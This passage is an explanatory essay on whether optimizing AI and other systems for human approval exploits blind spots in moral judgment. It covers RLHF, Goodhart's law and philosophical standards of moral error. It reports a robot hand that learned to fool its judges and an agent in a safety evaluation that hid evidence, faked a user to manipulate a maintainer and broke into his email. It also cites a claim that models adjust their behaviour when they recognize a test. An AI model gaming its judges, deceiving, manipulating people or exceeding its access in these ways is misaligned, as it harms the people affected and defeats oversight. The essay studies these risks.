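# Does optimizing for human benefit exploit blind spots in human moral judgment?

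## What is the worry, and where does it come from?

Anyone who tries to benefit people on a large scale, whether through a recommendation feed, a charity's budget or an AI model, needs some way to measure benefit. Most such measures rest on human judgment, such as approval, star ratings, clicks or answers to a wellbeing survey. The judge is the person or group whose judgment determines the score, and the proxy is the measurable quantity used in place of the benefit itself. Researchers in AI safety have asked since at least 2014 what happens when something searches very hard for high scores on the proxy.

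OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a small example of the basic pattern. A simulated robot was being trained to grasp an object, and people watched short clips of its attempts and picked the better ones. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from the one angle the judges could see. It learned this movement because it scored well among the many it tried, not because anyone had programmed it to deceive. The researchers fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene so that the judges could estimate depth.

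The worry is that a process that searches hard enough for outcomes people morally approve of will tend to find ones they are wrong to approve of.

The robot's judges were wrong about depth, not morality, and a few white lines corrected the error. A blind spot in moral judgment is a kind of case in which the judge's moral verdict differs from the one the same judge would give when informed, consistent and unmanipulated (or from the moral truth, if there is one). Some blind spots come from missing facts, as the error about the robot did. Others would remain even if the judge had all the facts, so supplying more information, as the white lines did, would not correct them.

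### How approval becomes a target

Optimization pressure is how hard a process searches for high proxy scores. Choosing the best of a billion plans applies far more pressure than choosing the better of two. The main reason to think the amount of pressure matters comes from image classifiers, programs that label photographs.

A classifier learns by gradient descent, a procedure that calculates which way to nudge each adjustable number in the network to reduce its errors. Someone can also hold the network fixed and use the same calculation to find which way to nudge each pixel of a picture to increase the error, then change each pixel slightly in that direction. The picture looks unchanged to a person, but the classifier now gives it a nonsensical label with high confidence. Such a picture is an adversarial example, an input that someone has designed or selected so that a classifier or a judge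 gets it wrong.

An experiment described in the 2024 essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* suggests that errors on contrived pictures can matter even if a classifier does well on real ones. Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell apart points on two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, in a space of many dimensions. The network made no errors on ten million test points, but its learned boundary was wrong along most of its axes, so it still misclassified some points on the spheres. Random testing had almost no chance of finding one, whereas a search aimed at such points could. The essay concludes that, for AI, a function that recognizes good actions almost perfectly on natural inputs may still be unsafe as the target of an enormous search.

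Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, makes human approval into a target of just this kind. Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), set out the method on which developers of language models later built. A program acts, at first at random. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and says which is better, typically within three to five seconds. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. It gives each clip a total score r and assumes that the probability of a person preferring clip A to clip B is

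P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

If two clips have equal scores, the person is equally likely to prefer either one. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring clip about a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, and a lead of 3 about 95 per cent. The program then practises by trial and error to raise its predicted score, the person judges new clips, and the cycle repeats.

The method is attractive because it takes little human time. Teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time, while the robot practised for some 70 hours. Across the experiments, people gave feedback on under 1 per cent of what the programs did, and the reward model scored the rest. Those scores can be wrong in two ways. The reward model may score wrongly something that a person would have judged correctly, or it may faithfully copy a mistake that people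 make. Only the copied mistake is a blind spot in human judgment, and a more accurate model of the judge would not remove it.

Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming that people answer at random in 10 per cent of comparisons. Random mistakes mostly average out over many comparisons. But when the same camera angle fools people every time, their mistakes are systematic, and a reward model trained on their judgments learns to treat the trick as success at the task.

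With language models, the reward model scores written answers instead of clips. The simplest way to use it is best-of-N, which means drawing N answers to the same question, scoring them all and keeping the one with the highest score. Raising N increases the optimization pressure. At N = 1 there is none, and at N = 10,000 the winning answer may be something the language model would otherwise almost never write.

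The more common way is to train the model itself towards higher scores. To discourage large changes in behaviour, developers usually subtract from the score a multiple of the KL divergence between the trained model and the model it started from. KL divergence is the average, over the trained model's answers y, of ln(p_new(y) / p_old(y)), the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become. If the trained model gives only answers from a set that the original produced one time in a hundred, in the same relative proportions, the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6. For a set that came up one time in ten thousand, it is about 9.2. The penalty depends on how far the behaviour has moved, not on whether the new answers are better or merely fool people.

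### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had made the general argument in 2014, before RLHF existed in its modern form. In his thought experiment, a superintelligent AI is secretly malicious, but its makers have confined it so well that it can only propose future worlds for people to inspect. If the inspectors approve of a world, that world comes about exactly as described. The AI's best move is to design what Armstrong called a "siren world", which looks irresistible but conceals immense suffering.

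The designer has room to do so because the inspectors' criteria are far simpler than a universe. Armstrong defines those criteria broadly, to include the inspectors' values, how they follow up a first impression, what summary statistics they ask for, and any ingenious checks they think up. The designer can arrange whatever the criteria don't cover as it likes. In Armstrong's account, the inspector who looks longest may even feel wiser about the nature of goodness, because the designer has prepared an answer to every doubt.

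He then argued that this could happen without anyone intending harm. If an AI could design such a world, that world is already among the possible futures, so anyone who searches all of them for the one inspectors like best may land on it.

Armstrong raised an objection to this himself. Hiding a horror takes extra machinery, whereas a world that really is pleasant has nothing to hide, so good worlds that look good could well outnumber the sirens. He answered with a second kind of trap, the "marketing world", which is the world that scores highest for seeming good. It need not hide any evil, but there is little reason to expect a world optimized entirely for seeming good to be good in other respects. Suppose two superintelligences are competing for an observer's approval. One looks after people who are happy and free to do as they please, and the other controls lifelike puppets that can display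 any feeling on cue. The second will win on whatever scale the observer uses, because free people do not spend their days displaying their happiness to a possible onlooker. Armstrong connected this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people make it the target.

On this account, adding more checks does not solve the problem. If a summary score is followed by an automated audit and then a human inspector, the search will favour worlds that score well, pass the audit and appeal to the inspector.

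Armstrong therefore advised searching less. One way is to define "acceptable" as a world that inspectors would call pretty good, and choose at random among the acceptable ones. He argued that traps are rare because they have to meet very particular conditions, so a search is likely to pick one only if it takes the highest-scoring world. Another way is to consider fewer worlds. A thousand random worlds would almost certainly include no siren, but probably nothing worth having either, and he guessed that finding a good one might take a trillion. He preferred a list built from real choices. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions about humanity's future give 2^25 combinations, about 33.5 million, few enough to make a trap unlikely and realistic enough to include something decent. This approach fails if one of the decisions is whether to switch on an AI that itself optimizes for the inspectors' approval.

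Armstrong offers an argument, not measurements. His figures of a thousand and a trillion are illustrations, and choosing among acceptable worlds is safe only if traps are rare among them. But anyone who accepts that inspectors can be fooled has to take seriously his point that this can happen without anyone trying to fool them. The mathematics of selection explains why errors would gather at the top of a ranking.

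### Wei Dai's analogy

Armstrong's inspectors go wrong largely because something is hidden from them. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital currency, located the fault in human values themselves. In 2018 Dai pointed out that machine learning systems in general are vulnerable to adversarial examples and distributional shift, so they behave badly on inputs unlike those they learned from. Dai saw no reason to expect human value functions to be exempt, and thought even an AI that sincerely tried to help could trigger these failures.

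Dai sketched several ways this could happen. An AI might give people power, or put them in new situations, faster than their moral development could keep up, until their values gave "essentially random answers". It might invent pleasures that some part of human motivation cannot resist, like today's video games and social media but stronger. It might respond to a request for help with an ethical question by producing an argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive. And an AI that tries to find out what people most want by testing options on them and watching their responses is in effect searching for adversarial examples to their values. This last problem could arise without any mistake by the AI, since people gave it the job of finding out what they want.

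The claim has a weak form and a much stronger one. Dai explained the difference in the discussion, when Paul Christiano, first author of the RLHF paper, asked what the analogy added. In the weak form, which Christiano did not dispute, some inputs make people behave badly by their own standards, and human judgment is like decent software with a few bugs in rare edge cases. Dai had moved from this to the stronger form, in which people probably judge sensibly only within "a small, hard to define region" of possible inputs and badly all around it.

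If the weak form is true, people can trust a judge by default, list the known bugs as they turn up and correct for them, and only a determined search is likely to find a new one. If the strong form is true, ordinary technological change could put people in situations where their judgment no longer works, even without such a search, and they might not notice. A helpful AI would also face a problem that Dai described. When a choice is unfamiliar, the AI cannot safely work out the answer from human values, and it cannot safely ask, because the question itself may change the person's values. Unless it did very little, it would do damage despite meaning well.

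Dai offered the strong form as a revised estimate, without experimental evidence, and admitted to having no formal account of what it means for values to "make sense" in one region and not in another. The closest thing to an everyday example was ineffective charities. Dai suggested that many of them may act as adversarial examples against the part of the mind that assesses whether we are helping. Christiano remained unpersuaded that the parallel with machine learning was a useful guide, because the details of the problem and the available solutions looked so different. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought that explicit reasoning might catch what snap judgment misses. Another reader asked how a value system could be wrong about values. The question hardly comes up with photographs, because people decide what counts as a bird and the classifier has to match them, but nobody sets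 such a standard for human moral judgment.

### Two neighbouring worries

This concern is different from the fear of an AI with the wrong goal, though the two are easily confused. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016) describes a simple version of the wrong-goal problem, in which a programmer writes a faulty reward function and the agent collects reward at the expense of what the programmer meant. One way to tell the two concerns apart is to imagine the human judges becoming wiser. An AI guided by their approval would become safer, but an AI pursuing a goal its makers never intended would stay dangerous because it isn't seeking their approval. In practice, the two problems can overlap. Developers who train a model on approval want it to be helpful, and if it learns to seek approval for its own sake, it has both a wrong goal and an incentive to exploit blind spots.

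Dai also treated deliberate misuse, where a person picks the target, as a separate problem, and thought it was harder in one respect. Someone who wants to change another person's values can easily check whether it worked, which makes manipulation a well-defined task for an AI to learn. Defending against it is poorly defined because no one has a reliable test that separates manipulation from useful information. The victim's weaknesses may be the same in both cases, but laws and access controls aimed at bad actors would not stop an AI that finds those weaknesses while trying to please its own user.

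### The worry in late 2026

Christiano doubted in 2018 that Dai's parallel added much, but he now describes RLHF, the training method he helped invent, in terms close to this worry. In November 2026 he gave the second annual Hinton Lectures in Toronto, hosted by the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he opened by saying there is "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, and that he defined takeover in terms of AI systems that pursue goals and that nobody can stop. This is the wrong-goal worry, but the wrong goals arise from training a model to satisfy a judge. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, summarizes the two men's view of RLHF as a temporary band-aid, because it rewards a model for a high score instead of teaching it to help people, and models are learning to game the grading. Hinton added that a system which produces "answers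 that humans like" need not be pursuing the goals its makers intended.

Christiano's example came from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute earlier in the year. An agent running on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had posted malicious code to the software-sharing site GitHub to complete a task, and a human maintainer stood in its way. According to Field, the agent hid the evidence, set up a second agent to pose as an ordinary user of the product and persuade the maintainer that the request was reasonable, and broke into the maintainer's email. The robot hand had blocked a camera by trial and error, whereas this agent tried to manipulate a particular person's sense of what other people found acceptable.

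Better judging is the natural response, but Christiano expects it to help only for a while. He told an audience that AI systems can recognize a test and already adjust their behaviour to what they believe the evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). In an interview, he said he expects closing off known tricks and building better graders to work for the next few generations of models, but thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

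## What would it mean for a moral judgment to be wrong?

Anyone who says that an optimizer has fooled a moral judge assumes there was a right answer for the judge to miss. A reader challenged that assumption by asking Wei Dai how a value system could be wrong about values.

The objection is stronger than it looks, because an AI that serves someone is supposed to treat that person's values as the standard of correctness, and nobody can call those values wrong without a second standard. If an objective morality provides one, developers should aim their AI at that and stop consulting human values. Otherwise, the person's values can't be wrong. The reader also doubted that a judgment about a bizarre situation is wrong merely because it is arbitrary. Any value that a person holds for its own sake is arbitrary in that sense, since a further reason for holding it would make it a means to something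 else.

Another participant posed a dilemma. If people can never recognize when their values lead them to a wrong judgment, nobody can solve the problem. If they can recognize it, their values taken as a whole already give the right answer, and an AI that modelled those values accurately would give it too.

Dai replied that some values are more arbitrary than others. A value that someone learned in childhood about familiar situations, or that has a deep philosophical justification, seems less arbitrary than one produced by a cosmic ray striking the brain. Dai thought that a verdict on something far outside anyone's experience was more like the value produced by the cosmic ray, and that an AI should not treat it as the person's real values. Dai also accepted part of the objection. People's values apply to their mental models of the world, so in a sufficiently alien situation the model may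 fail before the values can be applied. Dai answered that people could call a verdict wrong through philosophical reasoning, which might show how to extend values from the cases where they make sense to the cases where they don't.

A more practical answer to the dilemma is that people often recognize a mistake only after acting on it, as a chess player may find a blunder only after losing the game. An AI trained on quick ratings also learns people's quick verdicts, rather than the ones their values as a whole would support after a month's thought. But this answer, like Dai's, needs an account of what makes the later verdict better.

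### Standards of moral error

Moral realists have the most direct account. They believe there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks or feels. For a realist, a blind spot is any kind of case in which the judge gets those facts wrong, even if every human being agrees with the judge and always will. This fits the common belief that whole societies were wrong about slavery. Nobody can look these facts up, though, so a realist has to rely on indirect signs to detect errors. The essay *The despair of normative realism bot* sets out a non-naturalist version of realism, in which moral facts are something over and above the natural world that science describes, so no experiment can check a judgment against them.

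Other philosophers define the right verdict as the one a better-placed judge would give. In 1952 Roderick Firth described such a judge, the ideal observer. According to a reference entry from the Swiss university EPFL, this observer knows every nonmoral fact, can vividly perceive everything at once, has no stake in the matter, is dispassionate and consistent, and is otherwise normal. Firth excluded moral facts from the observer's knowledge because including them would have made the definition circular. On this account, a blind spot is any verdict the observer would not share. But Firth thought that any plausible description of such an observer would partly describe God. Ben-Moshe objects in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* that human beings then have no clear way to find out how the observer would react, and no obvious reason to care.

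Ben-Moshe prefers the "impartial spectator" of the eighteenth-century philosopher Adam Smith, which ordinary people can construct from experience. They notice that the neighbours who praise and blame them are often misinformed or self-interested, and they learn to imagine a spectator who is neither. This spectator may still share the blind spots of its society. Slaveholders, for example, may imagine a spectator who takes "all concerned" to mean all slaveholders. Ben-Moshe therefore adds a stage at which the spectator must consider everyone the action affects.

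John Rawls proposed a method that real people can at least begin. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains, it starts from "considered judgments", which people make when they are reasonably well informed, are not frightened or upset, and do not stand to gain or lose. They look for general principles that would explain these judgments, then adjust the principles and judgments until the two agree. In the "wide" version, they also consider rival principles, arguments against their own view and relevant scientific theories, and may revise any of their starting judgments. A blind spot is then a judgment they would give up in the process. The method can miss a prejudice that someone holds calmly and confidently, has no stake in, and can reconcile with their principles. No one can finish it either, because the full version would consider every relevant argument.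 But researchers can create the starting conditions, by supplying facts and removing people's stake in the outcome, and see which judgments change.

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith made the ideal judge an improved version of the person making the choice. This improved version has no false beliefs, has coherent desires that are immune to reasoned criticism, and advises the actual person. *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, by Tubert, defends the same model, on which a person's reasons for acting depend on the advice of a more rational version of that person. When the person is far from ideal, this advice can differ from what the rational version would do. Suppose someone has lost a squash match and is so angry that they would hit the winner if they walked over to shake hands. A perfectly rational loser would shake hands, but would advise the actual one to leave the court.

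Two people could each be fully informed and coherent and still want different things. Michael Smith originally solved this by counting as desirable only what all such people would converge on wanting. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) says his earlier book gave the wrong account of what makes a desire open to criticism, though he still defends a similar theory of value. The same problem affects any experiment on informed judgment, because the order in which people learn facts and hear arguments may affect what they conclude. There may therefore be more than one answer to what a judge would say when informed.

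Checking whether a person's moral judgments are consistent is easier than establishing which of them are correct. If someone approves of an act under one description and condemns the same act under another, at least one of those judgments is wrong. Suppose 100 people each judge an act under both descriptions, and 30 of them reverse their judgment. Then at least 30 of the 200 judgments are wrong, whatever the moral truth is. This makes inconsistency the most convenient standard for an experiment, and research on framing depends on it. However, it cannot reveal a prejudice that people apply consistently. It also requires the two cases to be morally equivalent, which is easy to defend for two wordings of one outcome but much harder for two different acts with the same death toll.

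Researchers can also ask people to judge the same case again after a week or a year and count the verdicts they take back. This exposes impulsive approval well. But people also regret sensible decisions that had unlucky results, and the most thorough manipulation produces no regret at all. A fully converted cult member, for example, will endorse the conversion for as long as it lasts.

### Approval, measured wellbeing and wellbeing itself

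An optimizer meant to benefit people could pursue their approval, their measured wellbeing (such as their survey answers) or their wellbeing itself. Robert Nozick's experience machine thought experiment, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), shows how much these can differ. Neuropsychologists offer to float a person in a tank and stimulate their brain so that, while inside, they believe they are really writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected most people to refuse, because they want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not only to have the experience of it.

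An optimizer of survey scores would put everyone in Nozick's experience machine, and they would all then report wonderful lives. If it optimized for approval instead, the answer would depend on when it asked. Most people might refuse beforehand, but once inside they would happily approve of the lives they believed they were leading. Whether the machine harms them depends on what wellbeing is. Someone who thinks wellbeing consists of pleasant experience will conclude, with some reason, that the readers of Nozick who refuse the machine have a blind spot. When the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine they had been in such a machine all along, many chose to stay, so part of the resistance may be attachment to whatever life one already has.

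Surveys can also go wrong without any machine, because people adjust what they want to what they can get. Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), called this adaptive preference formation. His example is the fox who decides that the grapes out of reach are sour. The fox stops wanting them without choosing to or noticing the change, and it would probably want them again if it could reach them.

Amartya Sen cited a survey conducted near Calcutta in 1944, a year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as bad or indifferent, but only 2.5 per cent of the widows did, although widows were generally among the most deprived people in India. An agency that allocated medical help by those answers would have sent it to the men. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), described malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable clean water.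 They apparently felt no anger about their situation until a government programme encouraged them to think they deserved better. If the goal had been to maximize satisfaction, cancelling the programme might have looked like an improvement.

Even if an optimizer could act on wellbeing directly, without relying on surveys, its designers would have to define wellbeing. If they defined it as pleasant experience, they would get Nozick's experience machine. If they defined it as the satisfaction of desires, the easiest method might be to make people want less. Nussbaum's alternative was a list of things people should be able to do and be, such as living in good health and having some control over their surroundings. A list like this is less swayed by people's resignation to their circumstances, but it depends on the moral judgment of whoever writes it, who may also have blind spots.

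### Approving the bad and rejecting the good

A judge can approve of something bad or reject something good. A search for the highest approval will exploit only the wrongful approvals, because a good option that the judge dislikes scores badly and the search passes over it. Wrongful rejections therefore tend to go unnoticed. Many people condemned in vitro fertilization before the first child conceived that way was born in 1978. An optimizer of their approval would never have proposed it, even if they were wrong. A judge who guards against wrongful approvals by rejecting anything strange will also reject more good options.

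When an optimizer produces an outcome that horrifies people, the flaw may be in its measure of benefit or in their moral judgment. The standard example is Derek Parfit's repugnant conclusion, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose an optimizer maximizes total wellbeing. A world of ten billion people with excellent lives, each at level 100, has a total of one trillion. A world of two trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, each at level 1, has a total of two trillion. The optimizer would select the second world, a choice most people find appalling.

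The obvious response is to blame the formula. But Parfit showed that one can reach much the same result by steps that seem harmless and never mention maximizing a total. The figures here are only illustrative:

- Start with ten billion people at level 100 and add ten billion more at level 50. The newcomers have lives well worth living and nobody else loses anything, so this does not seem worse.
- Now bring everyone to level 80. The total, the average and the degree of equality all rise, so this seems better.
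- Repeat both steps in the same proportions. After twenty rounds, about ten quadrillion people have lives at roughly level 1.

Anyone who rejects the final world has to reject one of the steps, or accept that a series of changes can make things worse overall even though no single change does. These options are also strongly counterintuitive, so at least one of our intuitions is wrong. The mistaken one may be our horror at the final world. People are poor at imagining the difference between a billion lives and a quadrillion, and may picture a life "barely worth living" as one not worth living. Parfit spent decades looking for a theory that would avoid the conclusion. In 2021, more than two dozen philosophers and economists argued in a joint article that avoiding it should no longer be a requirement for a good theory. Disgust at an optimizer's result is some evidence against the result, but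 not conclusive evidence.

### Can the origins of an intuition discredit it?

One way to decide which intuition to give up is to find out where each one came from. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, describe arguments that natural selection produced some human values in a way that gives people no good reason to trust them. They argue that AI alignment has to deal with these arguments, which recommend drastic revisions to human values.

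The best-known argument of this kind uses two imaginary cases. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander throws a switch and diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one. Most people approve of throwing the switch. In the other, the only way to save the five is to push a very large stranger off a footbridge into the trolley's path, and most people say that this is wrong. Philosophers have spent decades looking for a principle that would justify both answers. A rule against using a person as a means might explain why pushing is wrong, but it would also forbid throwing the switch if the side track looped back towards the five and the trolley would stop only because it hit a large stranger lying on the loop. Most people still approve of throwing the switch in that case.

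Singer (2005) argued in *Ethics and Intuitions* that there is little point in fitting a moral theory to people's reactions to trolley cases, because of how those reactions evolved. He drew on experiments by the psychologist Joshua Greene, who scanned people's brains while they judged such cases. Areas associated with emotion were more active when the harm was "personal", like pushing someone, than when it was like throwing a switch. The minority who approved of personal harm to save more lives also took longer to answer, as if they were overriding a first reaction. Singer's explanation was that for most of human history people could attack each other only at close quarters, so they evolved a strong aversion to doing that but not to throwing switches. He thought it made no moral difference whether a way of killing had existed for a million years or two hundred, and concluded that people should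 push the stranger. He considered the belief that five deaths are worse than one to be a different kind of intuition, a rational one.

Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, replied that the science contributes almost nothing to this conclusion. The difference in response times was also weaker evidence than it looked, because it came partly from questions to which nearly everyone immediately answered no, such as whether to push a hated boss off a building. When Greene and colleagues later left out such questions, they found no reliable difference.

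Berker's main objections would stand even if the data were perfect. Evolution also produced our ability to weigh consequences and do mathematics, so an evolutionary origin cannot discredit only the reactions Singer dislikes. To call an emotional reaction an unreliable shortcut, one must already know the right answers it misses. The better argument is that the reaction responds to how close and physical the harm is, which is morally irrelevant. But the claim that this is irrelevant is itself a moral judgment, and no brain scan supports it. The reaction may not even depend on how close and physical the harm is. The philosopher Frances Kamm imagined saving five people by pushing the giant turntable they sit on, which then rams and kills a bystander. This harm is close and physical, yet she judged the push permissible. A defender of the footbridge intuition can also say that weighing up deaths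 ignores something morally relevant, such as the fact that each person has a separate life.

Greene circulated notes in response to Berker in 2010 and developed his position in a 2014 article, *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality*. According to Bioethics Today's *Cognitive (neuro)science and bioethics*, he tried to identify where automatic reactions are especially likely to mislead and slower reasoning should take over. His main candidate was unfamiliar problems, because evolution, culture and personal experience have not had a chance to adapt our reactions to them. This is close to Dai's worry and does not depend on showing that one moral theory is true.

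Berker's objections show that explaining where an intuition comes from isn't enough to show that it is wrong, but they leave room for a more limited method. Berker accepts that whether someone kills with bare hands or from a distance makes no moral difference in itself. If almost everyone, including the person judging, agrees that a feature is morally irrelevant, but an experiment shows that changing only that feature changes the person's judgment, then that person has made an error by their own standard.

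### Telling exploitation from moral discovery

If an optimizer wins people's approval for something they would once have rejected, it may have exploited a blind spot or helped them see that they were wrong before. Observers who already knew the moral truth could tell the difference, but everyone else has to look for evidence in the approval itself. Four checks follow from the standards above.

The most basic check is full disclosure, where the judge learns what the outcome involves, how the optimizer selected it and who gains from it. In OpenAI's experiment, people would have stopped approving of the robot hand as soon as they saw a second camera angle. Another check is to have someone independent describe the same outcome in different words, or present the losses before the gains, and see whether the verdict holds. A third is to let time pass, preferably away from whatever produced the approval,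 and ask the judge again. A fourth, based on Elster's fox, is to give people back the options they had lost and see whether they still prefer what they settled for. Finally, the judge should hear from the people who will live with the result, since a verdict that lasts only while they are silent resembles the slaveholders' idea of "all concerned".

It also helps to know whether the same method could have won approval for the opposite conclusion. If a speaker can convince an audience of either side, the audience's agreement is better evidence of the speaker's skill than of which side is right.

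None of these checks is decisive. A real moral advance may lose support when people first hear the details, because the details are strange, and the people affected may themselves have adaptive preferences. But a stable prejudice that everyone shares could pass every check. Loss of approval is most informative when the judge can name the fact or trick that made the difference. Developers also have to keep the checks out of the score that the system optimizes. If they reward a system for approval that survives disclosure, the reward encourages it to learn which disclosures people find reassuring.

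## Why would a strong optimizer find rare errors of judgment?

Stuart Armstrong argued that a search could land on a trap that nobody had set. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge scores ordinary proposals exactly right. Their true values follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds are worth between −1 and 1, and only about one in 740 is worth more than 3. But one proposal in every 10,000 falls in a blind spot, where the judge gives it a 10 although it is really worth −3.

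This judge would pass most tests. It scores each blind-spot proposal 13 points too high, but its average error over all proposals is only 0.0013 points. The correlation between score and true value is 0.99. An auditor who checked 1,000 proposals at random would have a 90 per cent chance of finding no mistakes.

Suppose an optimizer chooses a proposal by best-of-N. Ordinary proposals almost never reach 10, so a blind-spot proposal wins whenever the N candidates include one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9999^N. For comparison, the last column of the table shows results for a noisy judge, which has no blind spot but adds a random error to every score. The errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and are unrelated to the proposal's value.

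| N | Chance that a blind-spot proposal wins | Winner's average true value, blind-spot judge | Winner's average true value, noisy judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 2.45 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 2.65 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 63% | −0.48 | 2.72 |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | −3.00 | 3.10 |

At N = 1,000, for instance, the best ordinary proposal is worth 3.24 on average and wins 90.5 per cent of the time, so the winner's average value is 0.905 × 3.24 − 0.095 × 3, or 2.65. This average peaks at about 2.74 near N = 500, and beyond about N = 8,200 it is lower than the average value of a proposal picked at random. But the winner's average score rises from 2.6 at N = 100 to 7.7 at N = 10,000, so anyone watching only the scores would think the winners were steadily improving.

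A strong search does much better with the noisy judge than with the blind-spot judge, even though the noisy judge is far less accurate on a typical proposal, with an average error of about 0.8 in either direction. A proposal usually needs both real merit and luck to get a very high score from the noisy judge, and on average half of the winning score reflects real merit. The blind-spot judge can give a 10 to a proposal with no merit.

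If the blind spot covered only one proposal in a million, the optimizer would need about 100 times as many candidates to find it, but would then fail in the same way. The size of the overrating also matters, because a search magnifies an error only if the error lifts a bad option above the best good one. If the judge gave blind-spot proposals a 2 instead of a 10, an ordinary proposal would beat them about nine times in ten at N = 100 and almost always at N = 1,000.

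### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four ways in which a measure can stop tracking its goal.

In regressional Goodhart, the measure equals the goal plus some noise, so choosing high scores also tends to select noise that raised the score. The noisy judge is one example, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives another, a coach who drafts basketball players on height alone. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure, but it is also the easiest to allow for, because anyone who knows how noisy the scores are can discount them.

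Extremal Goodhart happens when very high scores come from a region where the usual relationship between score and true value no longer holds. A wind gauge may be accurate in ordinary weather but read too low in a hurricane that exceeds its design limits. Similarly, the blind-spot judge's scores are exactly right up to about 4 or 5 but badly wrong at 10, and the data from ordinary proposals give no sign of the change.

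In causal Goodhart, acting on the measure breaks its link to the goal. For example, a teacher can raise students' grades by altering them, without teaching the students anything. Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own aims. In a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it.

An optimizer can find rare errors of judgment through extremal Goodhart alone, without intending to deceive. An AI that changes the judge's mind, like the agent that set up a fake user to win over a GitHub maintainer, also exhibits causal and adversarial Goodhart.

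### Heavy and light tails

The damage a search does depends largely on how often extreme errors occur compared with extreme merit. An error X is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential. In symbols, e^(tx) · P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every t > 0. Financial returns are a familiar heavy-tailed quantity. Normally distributed errors are light-tailed.

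The blind-spot judge's error never exceeds 13, so by this definition it isn't heavy-tailed. With enough draws, the judge's top-rated proposal would be a good one, because some ordinary proposals are worth more than 10. But those turn up only about once in 10^23 draws, so in any search that anyone could run, the error behaves as if it were heavy-tailed.

The correlation between a score and true value is a poor guide to how hard one can safely search. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when further optimization is useless and strong when it does harm. They suggest that with thick-tailed errors, selecting less than the top fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of options can backfire, where ρ is the correlation. This limit is about half the options if ρ is 0.9 and about 14 per cent if ρ is 0.99. Keeping only the top 1 per cent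 would require a correlation of 0.99995. But if the errors are normal and independent of true value, then by their formula, with a correlation of 0.99, one can select down to roughly one option in 50 billion before the score loses most of its usefulness. The blind-spot judge, with the same correlation, works best when the optimizer picks one option in 500.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines RLHF, where developers usually penalize a model for moving far from the original in KL divergence. It proves that this penalty can fail completely if the original model's scores are heavy-tailed. For any average score, however high, and any KL divergence, however small, some trained model reaches that score within that divergence. If true value is light-tailed, a model that close to the original cannot be noticeably better than it, so the high scores are almost entirely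 error.

The trick is to behave exactly like the original model nearly all the time and very occasionally give an answer with an enormous score. To raise the average score by about 10, the model has to give answers scoring above t with a probability of about 10/t. The KL divergence this costs is roughly

(10/t) × ln[(10/t) / P(X > t)],

where P(X > t) is how often the original model gave such answers. Suppose the tail is heavy, with P(X > t) = 1/t³. At t = 1,000 the model gives an extreme answer one time in 100, at a cost of about 0.15. At t = 1,000,000 it does so one time in 100,000, and the cost falls to about 0.0003. With the thinner exponential tail P(X > t) = e^(−t), the cost is about 10 in both cases. Under a heavy tail, then, the penalty is smallest for the rarest and most extreme errors.

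Kwa and colleagues also proved that if error and true value are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and true value has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty makes the expected true value grow without limit. Under these conditions, a flawed judge can be good enough for any amount of optimization.

Even under heavy tails, the useless high scorer is only one of many models that do well on the developers' formula, and training may produce a different one. Developers can rule out the useless model by limiting the score to a fixed range, but this can also remove useful incentives. If a stock-trading program's rewards have a maximum and a minimum, for example, it has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one, or a huge gain to a large one.

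To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored tens of thousands of texts, some made of random tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and some written by a chat model. The scores looked light-tailed, although the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. They then ran a directed search for token sequences that the larger model would overrate. The best one scored 2.2, against an average of about 0.3 for the chat model's ordinary answers. It was so improbable that giving it one time in 100 would have added more than 13 to the KL divergence and less than 0.03 to the average score. An optimizer could therefore gain little from rare, extreme answers on these reward models. The result can't be extended to the people whose preferences the models had learned, because a reward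 model may smooth over human errors or copy them.

### An early experiment on overoptimization

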